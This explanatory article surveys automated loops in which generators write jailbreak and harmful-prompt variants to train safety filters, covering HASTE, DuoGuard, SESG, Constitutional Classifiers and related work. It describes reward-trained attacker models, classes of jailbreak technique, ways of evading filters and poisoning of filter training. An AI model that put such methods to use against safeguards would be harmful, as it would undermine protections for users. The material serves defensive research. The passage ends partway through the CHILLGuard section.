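# Automatic feedback between detectors and data generators without human review

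## The parts of the loop and where the idea came from

A detector is a model that decides whether an input belongs to a class of concern, such as harmful text, an attack or a forged image. A generator is a model that produces examples for training or testing the detector or another model. When the detector's results automatically change what the generator produces, or what goes into the next round of training, the two form a closed loop. Developers build these loops because hand-written examples are slow and expensive to collect, and people often miss the inputs that a particular detector gets wrong.

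A filter that screens the prompts people send to a chatbot can be trained in an automatic loop. Its developers start from seed examples, which are prompts already labeled harmful or harmless. A language model, the generator, rewrites each seed several times, instructed to preserve the label, and the filter classifies every rewrite. The filter passes some rewrites of harmful prompts and flags some rewrites of harmless ones. A script adds these errors to the filter's training set, each with its seed's label, and retrains the filter. The script also trains the generator to make rewrites like the misclassified ones more probable, and then the next round begins. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind, DuoGuard, with eight rewrites per seed, in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*.

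Besides the generator and the detector, the loop contains a source of labels, an update rule and a held-out test set. The generator passes text to the detector, which returns a decision or a probability. To identify errors, the loop needs a correct label to compare with the detector's output. In the filter example, each rewrite keeps its seed's label. Other loops use a judge, which can be another model or a few lines of code that check for something specific, such as a phone number in a reply.

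Inherited labels can be wrong. If a rewrite of a harmful prompt comes out harmless, it still carries the "harmful" label. When the filter correctly passes it, the comparison records an error, and the next round of training pushes the filter towards flagging harmless text. The loop cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a hard one.

The update rule determines whether the errors join the old training set or replace it, whether the detector retrains from scratch, and whether the generator's weights change. The held-out test set stays outside the loop. Scores from inside the loop are hard to interpret because the examples change every round, so a drop in accuracy may mean that the detector has become worse or that the examples have become harder. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026), Chen, Aranda and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks began with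 about 4,500 attack prompts and set 1,000 aside before generating anything, so that every retrained version of their detector faced the same test.

### Where the detector's results go

The detector's errors can determine which data it trains on, its verdicts can serve as a training signal for the generator, or the two models can train against each other. Each of these connections has its own history, and evidence about one applies poorly to the others.

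Selecting training data by error is the oldest part of the loop, and it doesn't need a generator. A face detector has to learn from examples of things that are not faces, but these are too varied for anyone to pick a set by hand that covers them all. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) credits the solution to Sung and Poggio's *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection* (1994), which was to run the partly trained detector, add its false positives to the training set and train again. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade used the same procedure in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes* to avoid selecting non-face examples by hand. According to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), most successful object detectors relied on it in training by then.

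Labeling takes almost no work in face detection, because any face the detector reports in a picture of scenery with no people is a mistake. When a language model writes the examples, a detection is no longer guaranteed to be a mistake.

Boosting applies a similar idea to a fixed set of labelled examples. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduced a version that works in rounds. Each round gives more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, then looks for a rough rule that does slightly better than chance under those weights. A weighted vote combines the rules at the end. If every rule has a weighted error of 40%, the paper's bound puts the vote's error on the training examples below 0.3% after 300 rounds, but the bound doesn't cover new examples.

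Mutual training arrived with generative adversarial networks. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into an image, alongside a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image $x$ came from real data. The two pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

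At the theoretical optimum, the generator reproduces the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs one half for every input. This is a good result for generating data, but it leaves the discriminator no better than chance as a detector. The success of these networks at making images is therefore not, by itself, evidence that mutual training yields good detectors. A safety filter avoids this outcome only if harmful and harmless text remain distinguishable however the generator phrases them.

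Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that a generator can collapse into producing only a few outputs if it trains too long without an update to the discriminator. (Model collapse, in which models decay as they train repeatedly on generated data, is a separate problem.) The warning matters because, as *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) explains, a developer may freeze an optimal discriminator and keep training the generator against it.

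Early automated red teaming, in which a machine attacks a system to find its faults, also used a frozen detector to train the generator. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, while a separate classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. The generator's questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time before it was trained with the classifier's score as the reward, and more than 40% of the time afterward. Neither the chatbot nor the classifier changed during this process. It produced a large collection of failures, and repairing them was a separate task.

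Some loops fall between these cases. Chen and colleagues do not update their generator's weights, but in several configurations they seed the generator's next batch with attacks the detector missed, so the detector's errors still influence what it generates.

### What people still supply

"Without human review" here means that no person checks individual examples or labels between rounds, so there is no annotator to notice when a rewrite makes no sense or has the wrong label. People still choose the seeds, write the generator's instructions, define what counts as harmful, pick the judge and its threshold, and decide when to stop.

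People also label a lot of data before the loop starts. DuoGuard's seed set holds about two million examples from public datasets, and three annotators judged each question-and-answer pair in one of those datasets. The classifier that Perez and colleagues used as a judge was trained on a dataset that includes questions written by people paid to try to provoke a chatbot.

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) objects to this dependence. It argues that red-teaming research rarely addresses how to recognise harmful output and tends to assume a classifier that already does so. In its alternative, the red team starts with only a high-level idea of what failures might look like and must build the classifier by interacting with the model. Perez and colleagues partly accept this concern. Where a classifier raises many false alarms, they would use it only to find candidates for other classifiers or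 human annotators to confirm. Automation moves most of the human judgment to the setup of the loop, where one mistake in a definition or a judge can affect every later round.

### How a generator learns from verdicts

Reinforcement learning is the most direct method. The generator produces an example $x$, a reward function $r$ turns the verdict into a number, and the update makes high-reward examples more probable. The aim is to maximise the average reward, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)]$, where $p$ is the generator's probability distribution over examples. Against a filter, a natural reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter assigns to the correct label. The reward is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

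Nothing in that objective asks for variety. In the most successful run by Perez and colleagues, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. The usual brake is a KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another (it is zero when they are equal), and subtracting it from the reward holds the generator near its starting version:

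$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{start}})$$

A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the original variety but lowers the reward somewhat. The "invisible" run included this penalty at the weakest setting tested. At the strongest setting, the generated questions were about as difficult and varied as those that paid human adversaries wrote.

Preference training works from comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two outputs for the same input, a preferred one $w$ and a dispreferred one $l$, and minimises

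$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(w)}{p_{\text{start}}(w)} - \beta \log \frac{p(l)}{p_{\text{start}}(l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the generator shifts probability from $l$ to $w$, relative to where it started. In a detector loop, $w$ is a rewrite that the filter got wrong and $l$ is one that it got right. The starting version already sits inside the formula, which is why DPO needs no separate KL penalty; under suitable assumptions the two objectives have the same optimum. Deng and colleagues chose DPO over a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for stability and lower computing cost.

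Group-relative training (GRPO, for group relative policy optimization) returns to numerical rewards but grades on a curve. The generator writes several outputs for the same input, and each output's score becomes its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose an attacking model writes eight attacks, of which two succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The successes then score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, and the update makes the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Plain DPO has the same limitation, since it needs at least one rewrite that the filter got wrong and one that it got right. With both methods, the model therefore learns most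 when the attacker and the filter are somewhat evenly matched.

### How to score the two sides

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really belong to the class of concern. Recall is the share of inputs in that class that the detector flags. A detector can buy either one at the expense of the other, so papers often report their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

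The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector wrongly flags. For example, a filter might check 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and flag 120, including 80 of the harmful ones. Its precision would be 67%, its recall 80% and its F1 score 0.73. It would have flagged 40 of the 900 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 4.4%.

Precision, and therefore F1, depends heavily on how common harmful inputs are. If the same filter is used on a service where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, with recall and false positive rate unchanged, its precision drops below 2%, so nearly every alarm is false. This matters for closed loops because their data are often artificially balanced. Chen and colleagues, for instance, match the malicious prompts in each round with an equal number of benign ones. A good score on such a mixture is weak evidence of how many false alarms the filter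 would raise in ordinary use.

The standard measure for the attacking side is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It is meaningful only for a stated defender and a stated judge. The judge model that Chen and colleagues use scores each prompt and reply from 1 to 10 for maliciousness, and 65% of the first generated batch scored 1, so even a cut-off just above 1 would exclude that share of the attempts. Perez and colleagues' figure of over 40% is likewise the share of replies that their classifier labelled offensive, and false alarms would inflate it. The rate is even harder to interpret when attacker and defender both train, because it can stay flat whether both sides improve or neither does. Distinguishing these cases requires a fixed opponent, such as a frozen copy of an earlier attacker or defender.

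## Returning a detector's mistakes to its training data

The simplest closed loop trains only the detector. A language model with fixed weights writes examples, and those the detector gets wrong, known as hard examples, go into the detector's next training set. Some of these also go into the language model's next prompt. Face detectors in the 1990s also used hard-example mining, but their candidates came from searching photographs.

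Chen and colleagues built such a loop and named it HASTE, for Hard-negative Attack Sample Training Engine. A hard negative here is an attack that the detector misclassifies as benign. Their employer, Palo Alto Networks, sells security products, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their tables support a more modest conclusion than the one in their abstract.

### One round of HASTE

The seeds come from attacks seen in real use, public benchmarks, the company's own findings and hacking challenges. Chen and colleagues removed duplicates and labelled each prompt by technique as role play, objective manipulation (presenting a harmful aim as a legitimate one), obfuscation or other. About 3,500 prompts remained, excluding those held out. OpenAI's GPT-4o generates one new prompt from each group of five, for a total of 500 per run across the four categories.

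GPT-4o then answers each new prompt, and an open-source judge model called JailJudge scores the exchange. A harmless prompt can get the lowest score, 1, but so can a blatant attack that GPT-4o refuses, because a refusal is a harmless reply. The score therefore measures whether an attack worked on GPT-4o, whereas a filter should also flag attacks that fail.

The threshold therefore matters, but the paper gives it as 2 in the description of the framework and as 1 in the experimental set-up. At 1, the judge removes nothing, so the 65% of first-round samples with the lowest score all stay in the data as "malicious". Some of these would be real attacks that GPT-4o refused, and others may be harmless text with the wrong label, a problem discussed in its own section below.

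In some configurations, a paraphrasing model rewords the surviving prompts, or a script makes small changes to their typography or format. Benign prompts go through the same changes because the detector could otherwise learn to treat the changes as signs of an attack.

The detector, a publicly available classifier from the company Protect AI, then labels the batch, and the attacks it misses become candidates for the generator's next prompt. Chen and colleagues compared three versions of this prompt, each with five examples. Without mining, all five examples are original seeds. With balanced mining, two are missed attacks, and with maximal mining, all five are.

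The detector is retrained only at the fifth and tenth rounds. The round-by-round scores below are all for the original detector, which scored 95.9% before the loop began. The last two columns give the retrained versions' accuracy on the held-out test set, where the original scored 82.1%.

| Configuration | Original detector, round 1 | Original detector, round 10 | Held-out, retrained at round 5 | Held-out, retrained at round 10 |
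|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mining | 95.7% | 93.5% | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| No mining, reworded | 67.4% | 66.2% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Balanced mining | 81.6% | 83.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Balanced mining, reworded | 57.7% | 57.2% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Maximal mining | 58.6% | 55.2% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Maximal mining, reworded | 37.0% | 31.8% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

### What the mined examples added

Mining is clearly good at finding inputs that the detector gets wrong. Baseline detection drops from 95.9% to 31.8% in the last row, a fall of 64 percentage points, which the abstract gives as "approximately 64%". About 59 of those points came in the first round.

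The abstract describes this as a fall in the detection of malicious prompts, but half of the test data inside the loop are benign. A detector that labelled every prompt benign would still score 50%. If the score covers both halves, as the paper's description suggests, the detector must also have flagged many benign prompts.

The evidence that mining produces a better detector is weaker. Rewording alone, with no missed attacks returned to the generator, reached 93.9% on the held-out set after five rounds, as high as any mined configuration. On 1,000 prompts, an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so the differences in the table are too small to rank the best versions. Chen and colleagues say that mining at least halves the number of rounds needed. This is true compared with plain generation without rewording, which needed ten rounds to reach 92.8%, but rewording alone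 saves as many rounds.

They reply that harder examples probably make the detector more durably robust, but that the held-out set is too easy to show it. They could be right, since the original detector already caught 93% to 98% of the held-out attacks in each category, which left little room to improve. A harder test would settle the question, but they leave it for future work.

Most of the measured improvement was in false alarms. Accuracy on benign prompts rose from 70% to about 90% with mining, while accuracy on attacks rose by between 0.4 and 6 points, depending on the category. On held-out prompts altered with all three kinds of change, the mined versions gained more than 60 points on benign text but mostly lost ground on attacks, by up to 10 points for role play. In practice, then, retraining made the detector much less trigger-happy, at some cost in missed attacks when the text was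 unusual. (The category figures need some caution. The paper prints identical ones for two pairs of configurations whose overall accuracies differ, which can't be correct if the test set was the same.)

### Multiplying a few observed attacks

HASTE needs thousands of seeds, but a developer who has just discovered a new kind of attack may have only one example. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to train a filter from that one example. The method assumes that some attacks will always get through, and aims to block the whole class of attack soon after the first few are seen. A language model writes many variants of each observed attack, and the filter trains on these variants together with benign queries.

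The researchers tested five responses to six published attack strategies, with 1,000 generated variants for each strategy. Fine-tuning the filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, worked best. After one observed example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions that the filter had not been trained on. Refusals of ordinary queries barely rose.

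As a control, Peng and colleagues repeated the observed attacks until the training set was as large as the one with variants. The average attack success rate was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. The gain therefore came from the variety of the examples, not the amount of training. Using the strongest generator instead of the weakest also cut the success rate by about 40%, although the rate sometimes rose from one generator to the next stronger one.

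This design uses the detector's mistakes only once, as the attacks that got through. It doesn't check whether the filter would also have missed the variants, so the result supports generating more data around a known failure but doesn't test repeated mining. Peng and colleagues also assume that someone, or some slower automatic check, recognises a successful attack afterwards. They note that the approach suits cases where a single failure does little damage, because at least one attack has to succeed before the repair begins.

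Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the recognition step. Their filter represents each prompt $x$ as a list of numbers $f(x)$ and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the prompt counts as novel and triggers a small update to the filter, with no generation step. In the paper's tests, the filter picked out unseen attacks with an F1 score of 96% and needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence rate, compared with four for Llama Guard. After updating, the filter's median F1 on familiar kinds of prompt was still 85%.

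AdaptiveGuard's novelty trigger can miss a new kind of harm expressed in ordinary language. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested AdaptiveGuard on a new category of political misinformation. The trigger never fired, and the F1 score was 19%. The comparison comes from the builders of a rival system, but the failure follows directly from how the trigger works.

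### Mistakes alone make a poor training set

The rival system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), updates a filter that the security vendor Sangfor runs for its customers. Several of the researchers work or interned at Sangfor. Each round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples of it. Three language models use these to write about 4,000 harmful and benign examples, and automatic checks send faulty ones back for repair. The current filter then classifies every example eight times. An example counts as hard if the filter gets it wrong even once, or if the filter's average confidence is 80% or lower.

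SESG keeps all the hard examples and a smaller number of easy ones, sampling at a higher rate from the label that the filter already handles well. It then retrains the filter from the base model on everything retained so far. A new version goes live if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has dropped by no more than five points on any earlier threat.

Ming and colleagues tested whether the easy examples matter. On a gambling threat, training on the hard examples alone gave an F1 score of 90.1%, compared with 97.3% for the whole batch and 98.6% for SESG's mixture. On role-play attacks, the corresponding scores were 89.4%, 98.5% and 98.4%.

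They attribute this to the direction of the errors. The existing filter missed most of the gambling prompts, so its mistakes were mainly harmful examples, and a training set made only of them is lopsided. The resulting filter wrongly flagged 8.8% of benign prompts, compared with 2.0% after training on the whole batch. The hard-only sets were also smaller, which may account for part of the loss. Size can't explain all of it, because a mixture with the two rates for easy examples reversed contained more gambling data than SESG's and still scored only 94.0%.

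Detector feedback in SESG mainly reduced the amount of training data needed. SESG's mixture did about as well as the full batch with 56% to 69% of the new examples. Later rounds also train on less data because each one reuses the retained sets.

SESG's production record is more impressive. From April to June 2026, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without the security staff taking over. Each of the 14 took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The test sets came largely from real customer traffic. However, the paper appears to report as results the same scores that decided whether a version could go live. If so, the tests were not fully independent of the feedback loop.

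### Generating data from written rules

A developer can also generate training data without feedback from the detector. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starting from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training writes queries and replies for each category. Other steps translate and paraphrase them, and another model writes attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The published description, which omits some details for security reasons, includes no step that selects examples based on the classifier's errors.

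Classifiers for chemical-weapons content cut the success rate of a varied set of attacks from 86% to under 5%, while refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. This shows that a classifier can improve a great deal without a closed loop. It doesn't show whether rule-based generation is better than error mining, because no paper here compares the two on the same detector and test.

In Sharma and colleagues' work, feedback went through people. An earlier prototype held up against more than 3,000 estimated hours of human attacks but refused about 44% of traffic. The researchers responded by expanding the list of permitted content, recalibrating the thresholds and varying the data more.

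*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) continued this approach. Further testing showed that the earlier system was vulnerable to attacks that scatter a harmful request across a long input and to attacks that disguise the reply. The old output classifier evaluated replies without their prompts. More training examples could not have fully fixed this, because some disguised replies look harmless without the question. The new classifier evaluates the prompt and reply together and is trained on the same kind of synthetic data.

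Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old design in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the new one in 226,000. The final version, which adds a first-stage check on the chatbot's internal activity that takes little compute, had one in about 198,000 attempts and refused 0.05% of real traffic. The rates are rough because there were so few events, but they fall with each version. Cunningham and colleagues mention using automated red teaming to improve the training data only as future work.

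### Where people intervene

| System | Automatic steps | Human steps |
|---|---|---|
| HASTE | Generation, judging, rewording, selection of errors, retraining | Collecting the seeds; choosing the judge, threshold and mixture |
| Rapid Response | Writing variants, retraining | The experiments supply the observed attacks; in use, people may have to find or confirm them |
| AdaptiveGuard | Flagging novel prompts, updating the filter | Building the first training set; setting the novelty threshold |
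| SESG | Generation, checking, selection, retraining, the test for release | Confirming each threat and supplying examples (about two hours); taking over after two failed attempts |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Writing and varying the examples | Writing the rules; attacking the system; redesigning it |

None of these systems relies on a person to check each generated example, but the two with results from live traffic, SESG and Constitutional Classifiers, still have people decide what counts as a new problem. Ming and colleagues list the human confirmation step as a limitation of their system, but they keep it because it makes the loop harder to poison. Without it, an outsider might send traffic designed to mistrain the filter.

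### The limit of a frozen generator

A frozen generator can only supply mistakes that it already knows how to produce. Suppose that it writes example $x$ with probability $p(x \mid s)$ when its prompt contains seeds $s$, and that $q_t(s)$ is the probability of drawing those seeds in round $t$. The batch then follows

$$p_t(x) = \sum_s q_t(s)\, p(x \mid s)$$

Detector feedback changes $q_t$, so the generator more often writes examples similar to earlier successes, but the feedback doesn't change $p(x \mid s)$. If the generator almost never writes a certain kind of attack from any seed, the loop will almost never find the detector's weakness to it.

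HASTE's early plateau fits this account but doesn't prove it. Maximal mining without rewording lowered the original detector's accuracy by 37 points in the first round and by only about 3 more over the next nine. SESG's one failure, on an attack in a language with little training data, is more direct evidence. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to generators that write poorly in such languages, and a second attempt with the same models didn't help.

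Even a large number of hard examples may fix only the kind of mistake they resemble. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, the researchers added up to 419 hand-picked benign prompts containing security-related language to try to reduce false alarms. No amount they tried helped with 872 difficult benign prompts from outside sources. They didn't try examples matched to those sources, so better-targeted data might still help. But a frozen generator can supply such data only if its seeds and prompts already steer it toward those examples.

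## Training a generator against a classifier

Training the generator on the classifier's errors can lead it to write attacks that a frozen generator would be unlikely to write. But while the classifier learns to handle one batch of rewrites, the generator learns to write a different one, and this cycle may continue without the classifier getting any better at real inputs.

Deng and colleagues address this worry mathematically. They describe DuoGuard as a game between the generator and the classifier, and prove that the two converge under certain conditions. But they ran the system under very different conditions, so the case for training the generator has to rest on experiments, and the results so far are mixed.

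### The game behind DuoGuard

Each seed $s$ carries a label $y$, harmful or harmless. Let $g(x \mid s, y)$ be the probability that the generator turns the seed into the rewrite $x$, and $c(y \mid x)$ the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The game is

$$\min_{c} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}[-\log c(y \mid x)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g_{\text{start}})$$

The first term is the classifier's average loss on the rewrites, which the classifier is trained to lower and the generator is trained to raise. The second term is the KL penalty, which constrains only the generator.

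If each player could optimise perfectly against the other's current behaviour, both updates would have exact formulas. The classifier's best reply is

$$c(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_s \rho(s, y)\, g(x \mid s, y)}{\sum_{y'} \sum_s \rho(s, y')\, g(x \mid s, y')}$$

where $\rho(s, y)$ is the frequency of the seed in the data. This is the share of the text's occurrences that came from seeds labelled $y$. If a sentence arises three times as often from harmful seeds as from harmless ones, the best classifier calls it harmful with probability 75%, whatever the sentence actually means.

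The generator's best reply is

$$g(x \mid s, y) \propto g_{\text{start}}(x \mid s, y) \; c(y \mid x)^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose that the starting generator is equally likely to write two rewrites, and that the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. With $\beta = 1$, the second rewrite becomes 1.8 times as likely as the first. With $\beta = 0.01$, the setting in DuoGuard's experiments, it becomes $1.8^{100}$ times as likely, or about $3 \times 10^{25}$. A perfectly optimised generator would stop writing the first one altogether. (The real generator gets nowhere near this, since it trains for one pass over the data at a very low learning rate.)

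### Why the penalty matters

A toy game shows what can go wrong without a penalty. In this example only, let $x$ and $y$ be numbers, and let $f(x, y) = xy$. One player picks $x$ to make the product small, and the other picks $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is $(0, 0)$, where neither player can gain by changing only their own number.

Suppose both players start at $(1, 1)$ and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1. The first moves to $x - 0.1y = 0.9$ and the second to $y + 0.1x = 1.1$, which raises the squared distance from the equilibrium from 2 to 2.02. Every step multiplies this squared distance by $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$, so after 100 steps it is 2.7 times its starting value. The players circle the equilibrium and drift outward, even though each always moves in the direction that would help if the other stood still. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it.

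We now subtract $\frac{\beta}{2}y^2$ from the second player's payoff. With $\beta = 1$, the first step leads to $(0.9, 1.0)$, and in the long run the squared distance shrinks by about 9% a step. A strong enough penalty on one player therefore makes both players converge, which is encouraging for DuoGuard, which penalizes only the generator. But with $\beta = 0.05$, the squared distance still grows by about 0.5% a step. With steps of this size, the game converges only if $\beta$ is above 0.1.

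In DuoGuard, the penalty also moves the equilibrium towards the rewrites that the starting generator would have written, an effect that does not appear in the toy game. A large $\beta$ stabilises the game partly by making the generator less adversarial.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Deng and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the objective is concave in the generator's distribution and convex in the classifier's. The result holds for distributions but not for the weights of a neural network, where the objective lacks this concave-convex shape.

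The second is that, for a suitable $\beta$, alternating best replies converge linearly to the equilibrium, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each pair of updates. The proof bounds how strongly each player's reply can react to a change in the other's strategy. If the product of the two bounds is below 1, any disturbance dies out. The condition is

$$\frac{4\,\gamma^{-1-1/\beta}}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta} < 1$$

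Here $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that the classifier may give to any label, $\alpha$ is the lowest probability that any text may have in the generated data, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the normalising constant in the generator's best reply. The proof also assumes a finite set of possible texts. Deng and colleagues note that the condition holds if $\beta$ is large enough, but they don't work out how large.

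It has to be enormous. If there are $N$ possible rewrites, $\alpha$ can be at most $1/N$, since the probabilities add up to 1. With two labels, $\gamma$ can be at most one half. And $\delta$ can be at most $(1-\gamma)^{-1/\beta}$, which is the value of the normalising constant when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $1-\gamma$ on every text. Substituting these limits shows that the left side is never smaller than $8N/\beta$, so the condition requires

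$$\beta > 8N$$

Even if only 1,000 rewrites were possible, $\beta$ would have to exceed 8,000. At that value, a rewrite that almost completely fools the classifier (correct-label probability 0.01) would become less than 0.1% more likely relative to one that the classifier labels correctly (0.9). So the theorem guarantees convergence only for a generator that hardly responds to the classifier.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and DuoGuard may well be stable at $\beta = 0.01$, though the theorem doesn't support that conclusion.

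At equilibrium, the classifier does its best on the rewrites that this generator produces from these seeds. Attacks that the generator's starting version would never write play no part in the game, because the KL penalty becomes infinite if the generator writes them. The mathematics therefore doesn't support the broader interpretation by Deng and colleagues, that the classifier does its best to detect all possible harmful inputs.

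### From the game to the algorithm

In the real system, the generator rewrites each seed eight times, using one prompt for harmful seeds and another for harmless ones. A new classifier then trains from scratch on the original seeds plus all the misclassified rewrites collected so far that passed some basic checks. Finally, the generator trains with DPO. One round takes about 74 hours on H100-class hardware, including 48 hours for generation.

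DuoGuard departs from the theorem in several ways, some of them sensible. In the theorem, the classifier trains on everything the generator currently writes, in proportion to how often the generator writes it. DuoGuard's classifier trains on only the generated examples it misclassified, mixed with the original seeds. SESG's filter got worse when it trained on hard examples alone, so the seeds probably help by supplying easier ones. DuoGuard also departs from the theorem by retraining the classifier from scratch, which favours stability because the classifier doesn't carry over the quirks of earlier rounds.

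Neither player finds its exact best reply. The classifier is a network with half a billion parameters, and DPO uses only which rewrites were right or wrong, so it doesn't distinguish a narrow mistake from a confident one. The experiments also stop after two rounds, which is early for a result about convergence.

The assumption that most needs checking is that a rewrite keeps the label of its seed. Deng and colleagues have the untrained version of the generator rate each rewrite's harmfulness from 1 to 5. A filter then keeps rewrites of harmless seeds only if they score 2 or lower, and rewrites of harmful seeds only if they score 3 or higher. It also drops refusals and any rewrite whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters.

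The ratings also shape the generator's training. The preferred rewrite in each DPO pair must both fool the classifier and have a rating that matches its label. The rejected rewrite is normally one that the classifier got right. If there is none, the algorithm can use a rewrite that fooled the classifier but has the wrong rating, which trains the generator not to fool the classifier by changing the label. Another team's experience, described below, shows why this is useful. However, the judge and the generator started as the same model, so the judge is likely to miss some of the label changes that the generator makes by accident.

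### DuoGuard's results

Deng and colleagues test DuoGuard's 0.5-billion-parameter classifier on six benchmarks, most of which they translated into the other languages. In English, it has an average F1 score of 74.9, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter filter. That is a striking result for such a small model, but its scores vary a lot between benchmarks.

| English benchmark | DuoGuard 0.5B | LlamaGuard3 8B |
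|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |

RTP-LX alone accounts for more than 60% of DuoGuard's net lead. DuoGuard is worse on XSTest, which checks whether a filter wrongly flags harmless prompts, and on OpenAI's moderation set. Its seeds include the training sets from ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the test data, but the classifier was still trained on many examples written and labelled in the same way as the test examples.

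Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters averages 75.7 in English when trained on DuoGuard's data, compared with 45.2 for the version of LlamaGuard3 that Meta built on the same base model. The difference must therefore come from the training, not the base model. However, it could come entirely from the seeds, since Meta didn't train its filter on them.

Comparing DuoGuard's scores across rounds gives better evidence about the loop, because the seeds and the base model stay the same. Scores rise substantially in French, Spanish and German after the first round. After the second, the scores in those three languages are about equal and closer to the English score.

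The generator trains at the end of each round, so the rewrites in the first round come from a generator that has not yet been trained against the classifier. The gains in that round therefore can't come from the generator learning the classifier's weaknesses. They could come from selecting the classifier's mistakes, a kind of feedback that HASTE and SESG already use, or just from having more data.

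The language mix is the other complication. English makes up 81% of the seed data but only 13% of the first round's synthetic data, which is 35% German, 27% French and 24% Spanish. Changing the mix can raise scores considerably even without a loop. In another DuoGuard experiment, adding the French seeds to an English-only training set raised F1 on the French version of OpenAI's moderation benchmark from 51.3 to 65.2. The Spanish score rose by 7.4 points and the German score by 12.9.

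The classifier's errors may have shifted the mix of languages, because the algorithm keeps only misclassified rewrites and a classifier that is weak in German will get more German wrong. If so, the feedback was useful, but a developer who noticed that the seeds were mostly English could have added more German text without it. Deng and colleagues don't report the test needed to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the language mix, which is a version that adds the same number of rewrites per language, chosen at random and written by a frozen generator.

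### CHILLGuard's untrained generator

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes something close to that control for a similar system in Chinese. It adapts DuoGuard's method to a filter with 31 categories of harm based on Chinese regulations. The seed set has about 405,000 examples, and the generator produces four rewrites of each.

They first train a classifier on the seeds alone. In the next round, the untrained generator rewrites the seeds, and a new classifier trains on the seeds plus all the rewrites, including those that the earlier classifier would have got right. This second classifier then labels the rewrites, while the untrained generator gives each one a quality score from 1 to 5. The label, the prediction and the score together put every rewrite in one of four difficulty levels:

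| Level | Classifier's prediction | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 3 or higher |
| 2 | Wrong | Below 3 |
| 3 | Right | Below 3 |
| 4 | Right | 3 or higher |

Each preference pair contains a rewrite that fooled the classifier and one that didn't. The first choice is level 1 over level 4, then level 1 over level 3, then level 2 over level 4. The method never pairs level 2 with level 3, because comparing two poor rewrites would mostly add noise. After training on these pairs, the generator rewrites the seeds again, and the final classifier trains only on the seeds and the new rewrites.

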